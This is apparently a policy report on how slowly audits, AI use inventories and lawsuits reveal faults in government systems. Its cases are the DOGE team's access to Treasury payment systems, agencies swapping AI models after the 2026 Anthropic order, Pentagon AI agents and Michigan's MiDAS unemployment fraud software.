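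Cabinet departments took an average of 53 days to release these reports from 2020 to 2024, but 106 days for the period that ended in September 2025. The 43-day lapse in funding that autumn probably explains part of the delay, and the average returned to normal in the next round. The homeland security IG's report for September 2025 took nine months to reach the public, and its report for March 2026 was still not out in mid-August.

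The law's fastest alert is the seven-day report to Congress on "particularly serious or flagrant" problems. An IG can also publish a short management alert before finishing an audit. The Niskanen Center notes that the pandemic oversight committee and the Justice Department's IG go further and monitor spending as it happens. Once the claims agency's IG knew of the fault, an alert could cut months from the publication latency.

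Investigations can also run far past their legal deadlines. A committee of the IGs' council investigates complaints about senior officials in IG offices, and the law gives it 150 days to complete an investigation. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) reviewed five of these investigations and found that they had taken between 427 and 1,246 days. The committee was supposed to tell Congress when an investigation ran late, but in some instances it didn't.

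### Fewer staff and fewer reports

IG offices have shrunk since President Trump began his second term in January 2025. He has dismissed 11 of the 13 IGs at cabinet departments. By the end of May 2026, the average cabinet department's IG office had 19 percent fewer staff than in December 2024, a level the administration had not expected to reach until late 2027. In the first half of fiscal 2026, these offices issued an average of 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than in a typical half-year from 2020 to 2024.

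The three offices with the deepest staff cuts also had the steepest falls in investigative reports.

| IG office | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

The Partnership for Public Service suggests that investigations suffer most because they are largely optional, while laws require many audits. That seems plausible, although three offices are too few to prove it. At the Department of Education, the number of audit reports fell by 66 percent, so the drop there was not confined to optional work. Counting reports also gives a study of one clinic the same weight as a study of a whole department, but the Partnership saw little reason to think that the offices were writing fewer but more ambitious reports.

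### The DOGE team at Treasury

A case involving one of the shrinking offices, at the Treasury, shows unusually clearly how audits handle rapid change. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to set up teams for his Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an effort to modernize federal technology and cut waste. Two members of the Treasury's team gained access to the payment systems of the Bureau of the Fiscal Service. The bureau makes most federal payments, worth more than $6 trillion in fiscal 2025.

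One of the two had direct access and left after 16 days. Members of Congress asked GAO to look into it, and the Treasury's IG separately audited the payment systems. This timeline draws mostly on GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days from the email |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | Treasury appoints the employee | −9 |
| 30 January | Employee emails payment data to another agency | 0 |
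| 31 January | Bureau grants the power to alter one system's data, by mistake | 1 |
| 1 February | Bureau corrects the mistake | 2 |
| 5 February | Employee first logs in to that system | 6 |
| 6 February | Employee resigns and loses all access | 7 |
| March 2025 | Treasury discloses the email in court; GAO begins its audit | 30 to 60 |
| 28 April 2026 | GAO publishes its report | 453 |
| 8 June 2026 | Treasury's IG publishes its report | 494 |

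The mistaken permission was potentially the more dangerous event. The system holds the payment files that agencies submit, and the employee could have used the account to change the amounts. An administrator had misread the request, which had changed several times between "read-only" and "read/write". The bureau found and corrected the error within a day, without an outside auditor and before the employee had ever logged in.

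The employee emailed a spreadsheet to two members of the DOGE team at the General Services Administration without the required approval. It listed names and payment amounts for more than 350 people whom the US foreign aid agency had paid over three days in January. The email included the file's password. The bureau's leak-detection software did not block the email because it mainly checked for personal data going outside the government. Staff found the email only when they examined the employee's laptop after the resignation.

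GAO also found that the bureau had fully implemented only 5 of the 14 security controls GAO tested. The employee had not completed security training or signed the bureau's rules for using its systems. Officials had assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had already signed. When they discovered the mistake and asked the employee to sign, the employee resigned the same day without doing so.

### What the auditors could still reconstruct

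More than a year later, GAO could still use the logs to examine the most important question, whether the employee had changed any data. The logs recorded when the account gained and lost the ability to do so, and GAO found no evidence that the employee had used it. The request form still showed the confusing amendments. The laptop held the email and a record that it had blocked someone's attempt to connect a USB device. GAO did not have the device and could not determine whether the attempt had broken any rules.

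The other team member left a much less complete record. This person had "over the shoulder" access, meaning they asked bureau staff to open a system and show them the data on screen. The logs would have recorded only the staff member's account, so the bureau could not give GAO a full list of what the team member had seen. GAO tried to contact both former employees and received no reply. An AI agent that worked through an employee's account could leave the same gap in the logs.

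The details of some conversations were also lost. Bureau officials said they had briefed the employee on protecting data, but they had no record of the topics. They also said they had discussed the email with the privacy office and judged the disclosure low-risk. That discussion was by phone, and the office's director had since retired.

By the time GAO published its report, the bureau could not take back the email and had missed the chance for an exit interview. GAO recommended that the bureau still try to hold one and get the missing signature. The bureau replied that its exit procedures did not apply to Treasury employees, but it agreed to three of GAO's six recommendations: to require training before granting access, to check that access matches what officials approved, and to control sensitive emails better. These changes can protect the data when others are given broad access in the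 future.

The two audits also judged the same facts differently. Treasury OIG's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) mentioned the mistaken permission but did not count it as a finding, because the bureau had corrected it before anyone used it. GAO treated it as evidence of a weak process. The IG blamed the email partly on the bureau's own policy, which was unclear about when names and payment amounts needed encryption. Both audits' positions are defensible, and the disagreement shows why this work takes time. Auditors can establish what happened from the logs, but they still have to decide whether it broke a rule and who was at fault.

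The IG's audit covered the payment systems more broadly, and its other findings show which faults a slow audit can still correct. International payments through one system had never been checked against lists of people who owed the government money, although the system began in early 2004. The fault was still there 22 years later, so the recommendation to fix it was still useful. By contrast, an agency had sent nearly $300,000 in duplicate payments but recovered the money after 38 days, long before the audit was finished. The IG also recommended better instructions for changing access to a payment database. By the time the bureau responded, it had moved the database to a different computer system and written new procedures.

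Even the debt problem was hard to measure afterward. Treasury OIG asked the bureau to compare payments from the winter of 2024–25 with its debt records. The bureau could not match them against the records from that time, so it used those from December 2025. The comparison showed over 13,000 payments, totaling more than $18 million, to people with recorded debts. Some of those people may not have owed anything when they were paid, and not every payment was eligible for a deduction.

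People made all the changes in the DOGE episode, at the speed of filling in forms and sending emails. Prominent members of Congress wanted answers and GAO began work within about two months, but its report still took 13 months. Lawsuits produced a public account of the email more than a year before either audit, although the court filings did not assess the bureau's controls.

### Waiting for an audit to begin

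Most faults attract much less attention than DOGE did, and an agency may go years before anyone audits the activity in question. A simple model can estimate the wait. Suppose auditors choose their subjects every *P* years and each time select a given activity with probability *q*. If the fault begins at a random moment between two rounds of selection, the next round is on average *P*/2 years away. The auditors will need 1/*q* rounds on average to select the activity, so after the next round there are another 1/*q* − 1 to wait for. Adding the two parts gives

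expected wait = *P*/2 + *P*(1/*q* − 1) = *P*(1/*q* − 1/2).

If auditors choose what to audit once a year and a program has a one-in-five chance of being chosen each time, the expected wait is 1 × (5 − 0.5) = 4.5 years. If the audit then takes 13 months, as GAO's did at the Treasury, the average time until the report is published is about 5.6 years. The one-in-five chance is only an illustration, since a large program may be audited every year and a small office may go decades without an audit.

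Actual times vary widely around the average. The auditors have about an even chance of selecting the activity within the first three years and an 11 percent chance of passing it over ten times in a row.

| Situation | Wait for coverage | Audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chance in five each year | 4.5 years | 13 months | 5.6 years |
| Same chance, faster audit | 4.5 years | 3 months | 4.8 years |
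| 15 percent fewer audits | 5.4 years | 13 months | 6.5 years |
| Fixed turn every five years | 2.5 years | 13 months | 3.6 years |
| One chance in two each year | 1.5 years | 13 months | 2.6 years |
| Complaint after 78 days starts an audit | 0.2 years | 13 months | 1.3 years |

In the basic case, about four fifths of the delay comes before the audit begins, so cutting the audit from 13 months to 3 would leave most of the delay in place. A 15 percent cut in the number of audits, like the recent average drop at cabinet departments, would add nearly eleven months to the delay if it affected all activities equally.

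In the model, each selection is independent of earlier ones, but real auditors remember what they have already examined. If they covered every activity once every five years, the expected wait would fall from 4.5 years to 2.5 without any additional audits. Auditors in the model also always find the fault when they cover the activity. If they had an independent 50% chance of finding it each time, the expected wait would be 9.5 years, the same as if *q* were 0.1.

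Selecting by risk raises *q* where auditors expect trouble. The Gateway audit targeted suspicious diagnoses, and four fifths of the cases it sampled were wrong. But the auditors knew what to look for because they had studied how miscoding happens. A new AI system might fail in a way nobody has seen before, which no risk score would identify. An office could still prioritize any program that had recently changed its software, if the agency told it about the change.

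Complaints can shorten the wait much more. In the example of the misread leases, a supervisor noticed the pattern after 78 days and told the IG. If the IG then immediately began a 13-month audit, the total wait would be 1.3 years. This depends on someone seeing enough cases to recognize a pattern, and on the IG having staff free to follow it up.

Another assumption in the model, that the fault stays in place until the auditors arrive, suits old agencies better than AI-run ones. If the agency instead replaces its AI model after 30 days and the fault disappears with it, the chance that a yearly selection date falls within those 30 days and that the auditors pick the activity is 0.2 × 30/365, or about 1.6 percent. Auditors who came later could find the fault and identify the people it had harmed only if the agency had kept the old AI model, its instructions and a log of its decisions.

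## Federal agencies that changed AI models within days in 2026

Some federal agencies have replaced an AI model in far less than 30 days. On Friday, 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using products from Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. By Monday, the State Department was moving its internal chatbot to a model from OpenAI, a competitor, and several other agencies had cut off Claude. Five weeks after the order, a court had blocked it and Claude was back on the government's shared AI platform. Most of these changes have exact dates, which is unusual for changes in agency software, because officials announced many of them and a lawsuit later made some of the officials' internal messages public.

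### The order and the response

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for terms that allowed every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. The president posted his order at 3:47 p.m. that day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

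Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The administration argued that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. The Justice Department told the court that the company's terms of service had become "unacceptable to the Executive Branch" for national security reasons, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026). Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military systems.

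The president told agencies to stop immediately, but he allowed six months for "agencies like" the Pentagon without saying which agencies qualified. Most of the dates below come from the court's order. Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reported the State Department's move.

| Agency | Step | Date | Days from the order |
|---|---|---|---|
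| General Services Administration (GSA) | Suspended Claude on USAi, a platform that offers AI models to other agencies | 27 February | 0 |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | 27 February | 0 |
| Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable Claude | 27 February | 0 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorize Claude | 28 February | 1 |
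| State | Announced a new model for its chatbot | 2 March | 3 |
| Treasury | Announced an end to all use | 2 March | 3 |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance | 3 March | 4 |
| Pentagon | Told its components to remove Claude within 180 days | 5 March | 6 |

### What changed in StateChat

The best documented swap is the one at the State Department, where thousands of employees use a chatbot called StateChat to summarize, draft and translate documents. Geo News reported in *US State Department switches to OpenAI as American agencies start phasing out* that officials wrote in a memo that StateChat would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now".

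According to Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic*, the State Department's chatbot had been running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with training data as recent as June 2025. Its replacement, GPT-4.1, had training data that ended 13 months earlier, in May 2024. That data did not include the result of the 2024 presidential election, a drawback in a tool for diplomats. Employees could still paste a recent document into the chat and ask for a summary. Those who had built their own assistants on Claude had until 6 March to move them to another model.

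StateChat kept its name and uses, and neither account of the switch mentions a change in who could use it. An internal department message told staff to remove Anthropic "as a sub", which suggests that it was a subcontractor on at least some of the work. If so, the main contract and the award on the public spending site could look the same before and after the switch.

The swap was a reconfiguration rather than drift because the president ordered it and the department's leaders carried it out. That holds even if the order was unlawful, as a judge later found. As with the misread leases, drift could still have followed, for instance if StateChat's older training data had led diplomats to act on wrong information about a foreign government. Neither Defense One nor FedScoop reported any such errors.

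In the dispute itself, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, used "drift" in a different sense, warning in a memo that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the company cannot alter a deployed model remotely and that the model changes only when someone installs a new one. If so, an agency could record the exact date of every model swap. Changes to the instructions and documents that an agency gives a model are harder to date, because staff may edit them at any time.

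### Agencies that needed longer

How quickly each agency switched depended on how deeply it had built Claude into its work. At the Treasury, about 100 engineers had used Claude to write code. A spokesman told FedScoop that they had moved "easily" to tools from OpenAI and Google and were testing one from xAI. The Office of Personnel Management had barely started using Claude. StateChat already worked with several companies' models, and a source told FedScoop that the order had shown the value of that design.

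NASA was in a harder position, with one chatbot in a pilot and another planned, both based on Claude. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* could not establish whether either had another model ready, but a spokeswoman said that NASA would meet the six-month limit. The health department disabled its staff's access to Claude at once but left in place the other systems that relied on it. On 2 March it told its divisions to identify those systems and look for alternatives, but not to change anything yet. An office that buys a finished product from a contractor may not know which model it uses, so even listing the affected systems could take a while.

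The Pentagon needed the most time. Its staff and cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, and they presumably test competitors' models too. Michael said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through the change, according to MeriTalk, which gave the deadline as 29 September. That is exactly 180 days after a memo the Pentagon sent its leaders on 2 April, so the department may have restarted the 180-day period that day. Even so, if the department met the deadline, the whole change took seven months, compared with 13 months for GAO's audit of the DOGE team at the Treasury.

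### Back within five weeks

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, barred the agencies from carrying out the president's order while the case continued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) delayed the injunction for seven days to give the government time to appeal. The government appealed on 2 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, but the injunction still took effect. On 3 April GSA withdrew its February announcement and, after a 35-day absence, restored Claude to its own chatbot and to its services for other agencies.

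Other agencies sent their staff copies of the injunction, according to the government's report to the court, which MLex covered in *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). Their employees did not necessarily all go back to Claude, since the injunction left agencies free to choose another supplier by lawful means. The Pentagon continued its move away from Anthropic.

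On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She permanently blocked the president's order and set aside the decisions of eight agencies that had ended their use of Claude, including State, Treasury and GSA. But on the same claim she ruled in favor of five others, including the health department and Veterans Affairs, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. The health department had called its shutdown temporary, and Veterans Affairs was waiting for guidance. The difference would have been hard to notice for an employee trying to open Claude on 3 March. An agency that reconfigures its AI every few weeks could describe nearly every change as temporary, so this part of the ruling may make such changes harder to challenge in court.

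Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, wrote that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as this kind of risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court probably would. The government's appeal in the San Francisco case was also still open in October.

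A court therefore undid much of the government-wide change in five weeks, while the audits described earlier took a year or more. But Anthropic learned of the order as soon as the president posted it, had plenty of lawyers, and stood to lose a great deal of money. A family whose benefits stop after an agency switches models may not know that the agency uses one.

### What the 2025 inventories listed

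These models should appear in agencies' public AI use case inventories. By the first week of March 2026, agencies had published at least 20 of the 2025 lists. FedScoop searched them that week and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. NASA's list gave the version, Sonnet 3.5, for its two chatbots. Veterans Affairs listed a cybersecurity tool from Andesite AI that used Claude through Amazon's cloud service. Reporters could use the lists that week to see which systems the president's order was likely to affect and ask the agencies about them.

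The inventories also left out a lot. The Treasury's list did not mention Claude, despite the 100 engineers. Agencies may name the cloud company or the contractor instead of the model, so FedScoop considered its count almost certainly too low. The inventories exclude most research, national security uses and everything in the Defense Department, which was the customer at the center of the dispute. Brookings added that they do not cover AI that the DOGE teams used, and that most 2025 entries give no details of how the system was developed.

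GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already found these weaknesses, with incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 AI inventories it checked. Some did not state whether a system was in use or only planned, and two included software that the agencies later decided was not AI. GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. The homeland security department responded with a new one in March 2024, but GAO found gaps in that too.

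It can be hard to tell whether two entries from different years describe the same system. Some agencies give each use an identification number, but the combined lists for 2023 and 2024 left the numbers out. Brookings instead compared agencies and use names, and matched just over 1,000 uses between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 lists had roughly 2,100 entries, so about half had no match. Agencies may have retired those systems or renamed them.

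Among the matching pairs, 32 uses lost their high-risk label and eight gained one. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The government had narrowed the definition of high-risk in between, from AI that "significantly influences" an outcome to AI that is its "principal basis", and agencies gave this as the reason for more than half of the downgrades. Some entries therefore changed even though the software may have stayed the same.

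### Two changes between two lists

A yearly inventory can also miss a change that is reversed before the next one. GSA removed and restored Claude after its 2025 inventory and before the next. If GSA publishes its 2026 inventory at about the same time of year as the last, names the models it offers, and still offers Claude when it compiles the list, the inventory would include Claude without showing that it had been removed and restored.

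| Date | Claude at GSA | What the yearly list would show |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 inventory | Available | Claude |
| 27 February 2026 | Removed | No list |
| 3 April 2026 | Restored | No list |
| 2026 inventory, early 2027 | Available | Claude |

Anyone comparing the two lists would conclude that nothing had happened. If a benefits agency had made the same two changes, its substitute model could have wrongly refused claims for those five weeks. An auditor who started from the inventories in 2027 would then test Claude and find no fault, and might never learn that another model had decided the claims in March.

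The chance of catching a temporary change is easy to estimate. If a configuration lasts *d* days, lists are *T* days apart, and *d* is shorter than *T*, then a list compiled at a random moment in the cycle catches it with probability

*d*/*T*.

A yearly list has a 35/365, or about 10 percent, chance of capturing a configuration that lasts 35 days. A quarterly list would raise the chance to 38 percent. A monthly list would be certain to capture it, since no month is longer than 31 days, but could still miss a configuration that lasted only two weeks. The gap between lists must be no longer than the shortest configuration an overseer needs to see. Catching a mistake like the one at the Treasury, where an employee had the power for a single day to alter payment data, would require a daily list.

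A yearly inventory captures lasting changes better than brief ones. If an agency switches models once and keeps the new one, the next inventory can show the switch but not its date, and on average the switch will be about six months old when the agency compiles the inventory. If the agency switches four times between inventories and ends with a fifth model, readers will see only one change.

Recording each model change when it happens seems more promising than taking inventories more often, because agencies already struggle to complete one a year and a monthly form would probably produce a lot of careless entries. The software could log the model's version and the date automatically, and the yearly inventory could include the log. Some security programs already require a notice when a system changes significantly.

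The public learned of the 2026 model changes from the press rather than from the inventories. Reuters reported the State Department's new model within three days. The official account, with dates for each agency, came in Lin's August ruling, a publication delay of 181 days, and the court had that evidence only because Anthropic sued.

### The Pentagon's 103,000 agents

The fastest growth in federal AI has been at the Pentagon, which the inventories do not cover. In March 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Designer to its AI platform, GenAI.mil. Agent Designer is a Google tool that lets employees build AI agents by describing what they want in ordinary language. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, employees built more than 103,000 agents in less than five weeks, or about 3,000 a day.

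On 23 June the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2026), reported that 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil and had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of agents in its first six months. A later Defense One page sponsored by Google, *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, put the number of agents at more than half a million, including 40,000 in the first week. By September the platform had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*) and about half a million "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

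On 31 August, officials announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Google's Gemini on the platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

The number of agents overstates how much has changed. By mid-April employees had run the first 103,000 agents about 1.1 million times, or fewer than 11 times each on average. A popular agent may account for thousands of those runs, so the typical agent had probably been run far fewer times, and many may have been experiments that their makers soon forgot. Employees were then running agents about 180,000 times a week, compared with a weekly average of at least 220,000 since the launch, so initial interest may already have been fading.

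The agents' tasks matter more. They are unclassified, and some of the most popular agents draft routine staff documents, such as reports on the lessons of an exercise. Others analyze images or financial data. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials encouraging staff to use the platform for reports to Congress. A person is supposed to review each draft before submitting it. An employee who builds an assistant to format such a report has changed how one person works, but the department's decisions can stay the same. In the earlier example, the agency's software refused valid claims, so the change affected the public.

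The line between the two is not always clear. Agents also draft "staff estimates" of what an operation would require. If an agent regularly underestimates fuel and the reviewers are in a hurry, its errors could affect a commander's decision even though no one gave the agent authority to decide. An auditor would need to know which drafts fed into which decisions, and with hundreds of thousands of agents this would be very difficult to reconstruct afterward. But the agent counts alone are no evidence that such errors have affected decisions.

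### Slow to start, quick to change

Outside the Pentagon, adoption has been much slower, and many of the uses in the 2025 inventories were still pilots or plans. The 11 small agencies that reported had 60 uses in total, about five each, while large agencies averaged 211. Of the roughly 33 uses at the Social Security Administration, 17 supported services to the public or benefits processing, so systems of the kind that could wrongly refuse a claim do exist, but there are not many.

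Brookings interviewed current and former government technologists to find out why progress was slow. They described a cautious culture in which a project often depends on one supportive boss. Skilled staff are scarce, and since the start of 2025 the government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Security approvals also take time. An agency that wants to survey the public about a new tool may need permission under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and getting it can take six to nine months. Brookings warned that a pilot could be obsolete before the agency expands it.

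These findings are consistent with the three-day swap at the State Department, because the obstacles mostly delay the introduction of new systems. Once a system is running, replacing its model can be a small technical job, particularly if the designers allowed for several models. An agency might spend two years getting approval for software that reads benefit claims and then change the model inside it over a weekend.

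The agency also may not be the one that changes the model. Contractors had helped build 72 percent of the fully deployed uses for which the inventories list the developer. Veterans Affairs bought the cybersecurity tool from one company, which ran it on a second company's cloud with a third company's model. Under such an arrangement, the official who fills in the yearly inventory may be among the last to hear of a new model.

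## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud system, 2013 to 2017

Budget and audit records that come out late are more likely to expose a fault if it lasts. For 22 months, from October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used rule-based software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to accuse people of fraud and fine them, often with no employee involved. The fines went into an account that state budget staff tracked every year. The agency later reversed most of the accusations.

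### How the software decided fraud

Michigan had been paying out too much in benefits. In March 2011 the state's auditor general estimated that mistakes and fraud had cost $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). Fraud was probably a small part of the problem. The House Fiscal Agency, the legislature's budget office, put it at 0.7 percent of benefits paid in 2009, according to Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015). The state signed a $47 million contract for MiDAS in July 2011 and cut about a third of the unemployment agency's staff around the time the system launched.

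MiDAS compared claimants' answers with their employers'. Steve Gray, who ran a University of Michigan legal clinic for unemployed workers, explained in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) that if the two differed, the system treated the claimant as the suspect. Some differences arose because the software averaged wages over a quarter. In a case that Metro Times followed, a lawyer showed that it had divided a woman's quarterly wages by 13 and assigned an equal share to each week, including weeks before she started the job. Suppose someone draws benefits for seven weeks, then finds work and earns $7,800 in the last six weeks of the quarter. Averaging gives $600 for every week, so this person seems to have hidden $4,200 in wages while on benefits.

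The agency then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Gerdes (2016), in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, quotes the state auditors' description of its two questions, which asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and why the claimant had expected to be entitled to benefits. The agency could still find that a person who answered "no" to the first question had committed fraud if they ticked one of three answers to the second, apparently including that they needed the money.

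MiDAS automatically found fraud if it registered no reply to the questions within 10 days. Many people never saw the questions, because the software searched up to six years back and the agency often posted its notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they returned to work. After a finding of fraud, the claimant had 30 days to appeal before the agency began collecting. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so a $6,000 overpayment could become a $30,000 debt. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds, and Gray said some people first learned of the accusation that way.

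In a fully automated case, no employee had to compare the records, weigh the answers or approve the fine. The first official to look at the evidence could be the judge who heard the appeal. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the state's technology department had described the lack of human intervention as part of the design.

The false accusations probably began as drift, though this is debatable. Officials had approved the automation and the law set the penalties, but there is no sign that anyone decided to fine people for honest mistakes. The accusations became harder to describe as drift once managers had heard the complaints and kept the system running.

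### From launch to repayment

| Date | Event | Months from launch |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | MiDAS launches | 0 |
| April 2015 | Claimants and advocates sue in federal court; appeals backlog peaks above 26,000 cases | 18 |
| 19 May 2015 | Gray and another professor write to the US Labor Department | 19 |
| August 2015 | Agency ends fully automated fraud decisions | 22 |
| 9 September 2015 | Claimants file a class action in state court | 23 |
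| 5 February 2016 | State auditors report on MiDAS | 28 |
| April 2016 | State auditors report on services to claimants | 30 |
| 1 February 2017 | Agency announces settlement of the federal suit | 40 |
| 11 August 2017 | Agency completes its case review and announces refunds | 46 |
| January 2024 | Court approves settlement of the class action | 123 |

The detection latency was at most 18 months, based on the date of the federal lawsuit. It may have been shorter, because lawyers had noticed a surge in appeals before they sued, and some agency staff had reportedly raised concerns internally. The correction latency was 22 months if correction means ending the automated decisions, and at least 46 months if it means returning the money.

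Sources disagree slightly about the dates of the federal lawsuit and the end of automated decisions. Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* places both in September 2015. But Metro Times had already described the lawsuit on 1 July, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) gives August as the end date. The September suit was the state class action, whose filing date appears in the court register in the agency's *Appellant's Appendix, Volume One* (2021).

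The agency told a local television station in the fall that employees would check the findings, but the state disclosed in court only in January 2016 that it had stopped using MiDAS alone to decide fraud. The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud* (2016) also reported that the agency had pulled about 8,500 cases back from the appeals system in August. After reviewing most of them, the agency still considered only 8 percent to be fraud.

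In an initial review of 22,427 computer-decided cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The agency then extended the review to every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results.

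| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

The agency reviewed all 62,784 unappealed cases, so there was no sampling error, but it was judging its own work. It said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. A reversal therefore removed the fraud finding but did not necessarily mean the original payment was correct. The investigators' results were better than the software's but still poor. Their cases may have differed from the software's, so the gap between the two rates does not measure exactly how much human involvement helped.

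The agency owed more than $20.8 million in refunds. By February 2019 it had paid nearly 40,000 people and was asking the public to help find about 500 others (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). The class action, which also sought damages, took much longer. A state appeals court dismissed it in July 2017 because the claimants had sued too late, but the case survived on further appeal. It ended with a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, which a court approved in January 2024 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

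### The penalty account, year by year

Fraud penalties went into the Penalty and Interest Account of the agency's Contingent Fund. Michigan's fiscal year ends on 30 September, so the system's October launch allows a clean comparison of the fiscal years before and after it. The figures come from Gielczyk's *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (2019), a brief for the House Fiscal Agency.

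| Fiscal year | Revenue ($ million) | Change in revenue | Spending ($ million) | Balance at year's end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 16.7 | +27% | 32.4 | 3.1 |
| 2012 | 18.5 | +11% | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| 2013 | 26.7 | +44% | 1.9 | 35.1 |
| 2014 (first year of MiDAS) | 29.4 | +10% | 1.1 | 63.5 |
| 2015 | 47.7 | +62% | 1.1 | 110.0 |
| 2016 | 61.0 | +28% | 11.6 | 159.5 |
| 2017 | 31.2 | −49% | 30.7 | 159.9 |
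| 2018 | 44.5 | +43% | 44.4 | 160.1 |

The account's revenue grew by only 10 percent in the first year of MiDAS, after growing by 44 percent the year before, so someone watching it for signs of trouble would have been more worried in 2013, before the launch. Revenue jumped in fiscal 2015 and peaked in fiscal 2016, after the automated decisions had ended, probably because the agency needed time to collect the penalties. Gray's memo to the Labor Department put the penalties for 2014 at about $57 million, nearly twice the account's revenue for that fiscal year.

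The balance is even harder to interpret, though it looks more alarming. Charette wrote that MiDAS had increased the agency's balance from about $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year. According to Gielczyk's figures, the account held $3.1 million in September 2011 and had already reached $35.1 million when MiDAS started, so nearly half of the increase came before the system was running. The balance also grew because federal funds covered most of the agency's administrative costs, so the agency spent little of the money in the account.

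The account also received penalties and interest from employers who paid their unemployment taxes late. In January 2019, Gielczyk still called the share of the increase that came from wrongly accused people "unknown".

The fund's audited annual statements for the year to September 2025 are dated 12 December, 73 days after the year ended. If the agency worked at that pace in 2014 and 2015, a reader could have seen the 10 percent rise in December 2014, 14 months after the launch, and the 62 percent rise in December 2015, four months after the automated decisions stopped.

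State legislators noticed the growing account and treated it as money to spend. In 2015 they widened its permitted uses beyond running the unemployment agency, and the fiscal 2016 budget took $15.6 million from it for a job training program. They also used $10 million to cover a budget shortfall, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy. By fiscal 2018 they were appropriating $73.1 million from an account that took in $44.5 million. Meanwhile, the agency presented the fraud it had found as proof that MiDAS worked. But a lawyer for the class action told Michigan Public (2017) that the state's audited statements showed its refunds were "a drop in the bucket".

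### Could a reader in 2014 have known?

The auditors had said in 2011 that the agency was missing fraud, and the state had bought software to find it. Penalty collections would go up whether the software caught more fraud or accused innocent people, so the increase alone could not show whether the software worked.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the problem precise. For any piece of evidence *E*,

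odds of a faulty system after *E* = odds before × P(*E* | faulty) / P(*E* | sound).

When *E* is a rise in penalties, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the odds hardly change. A larger rise would have helped only if the reader knew how much actual fraud there was.

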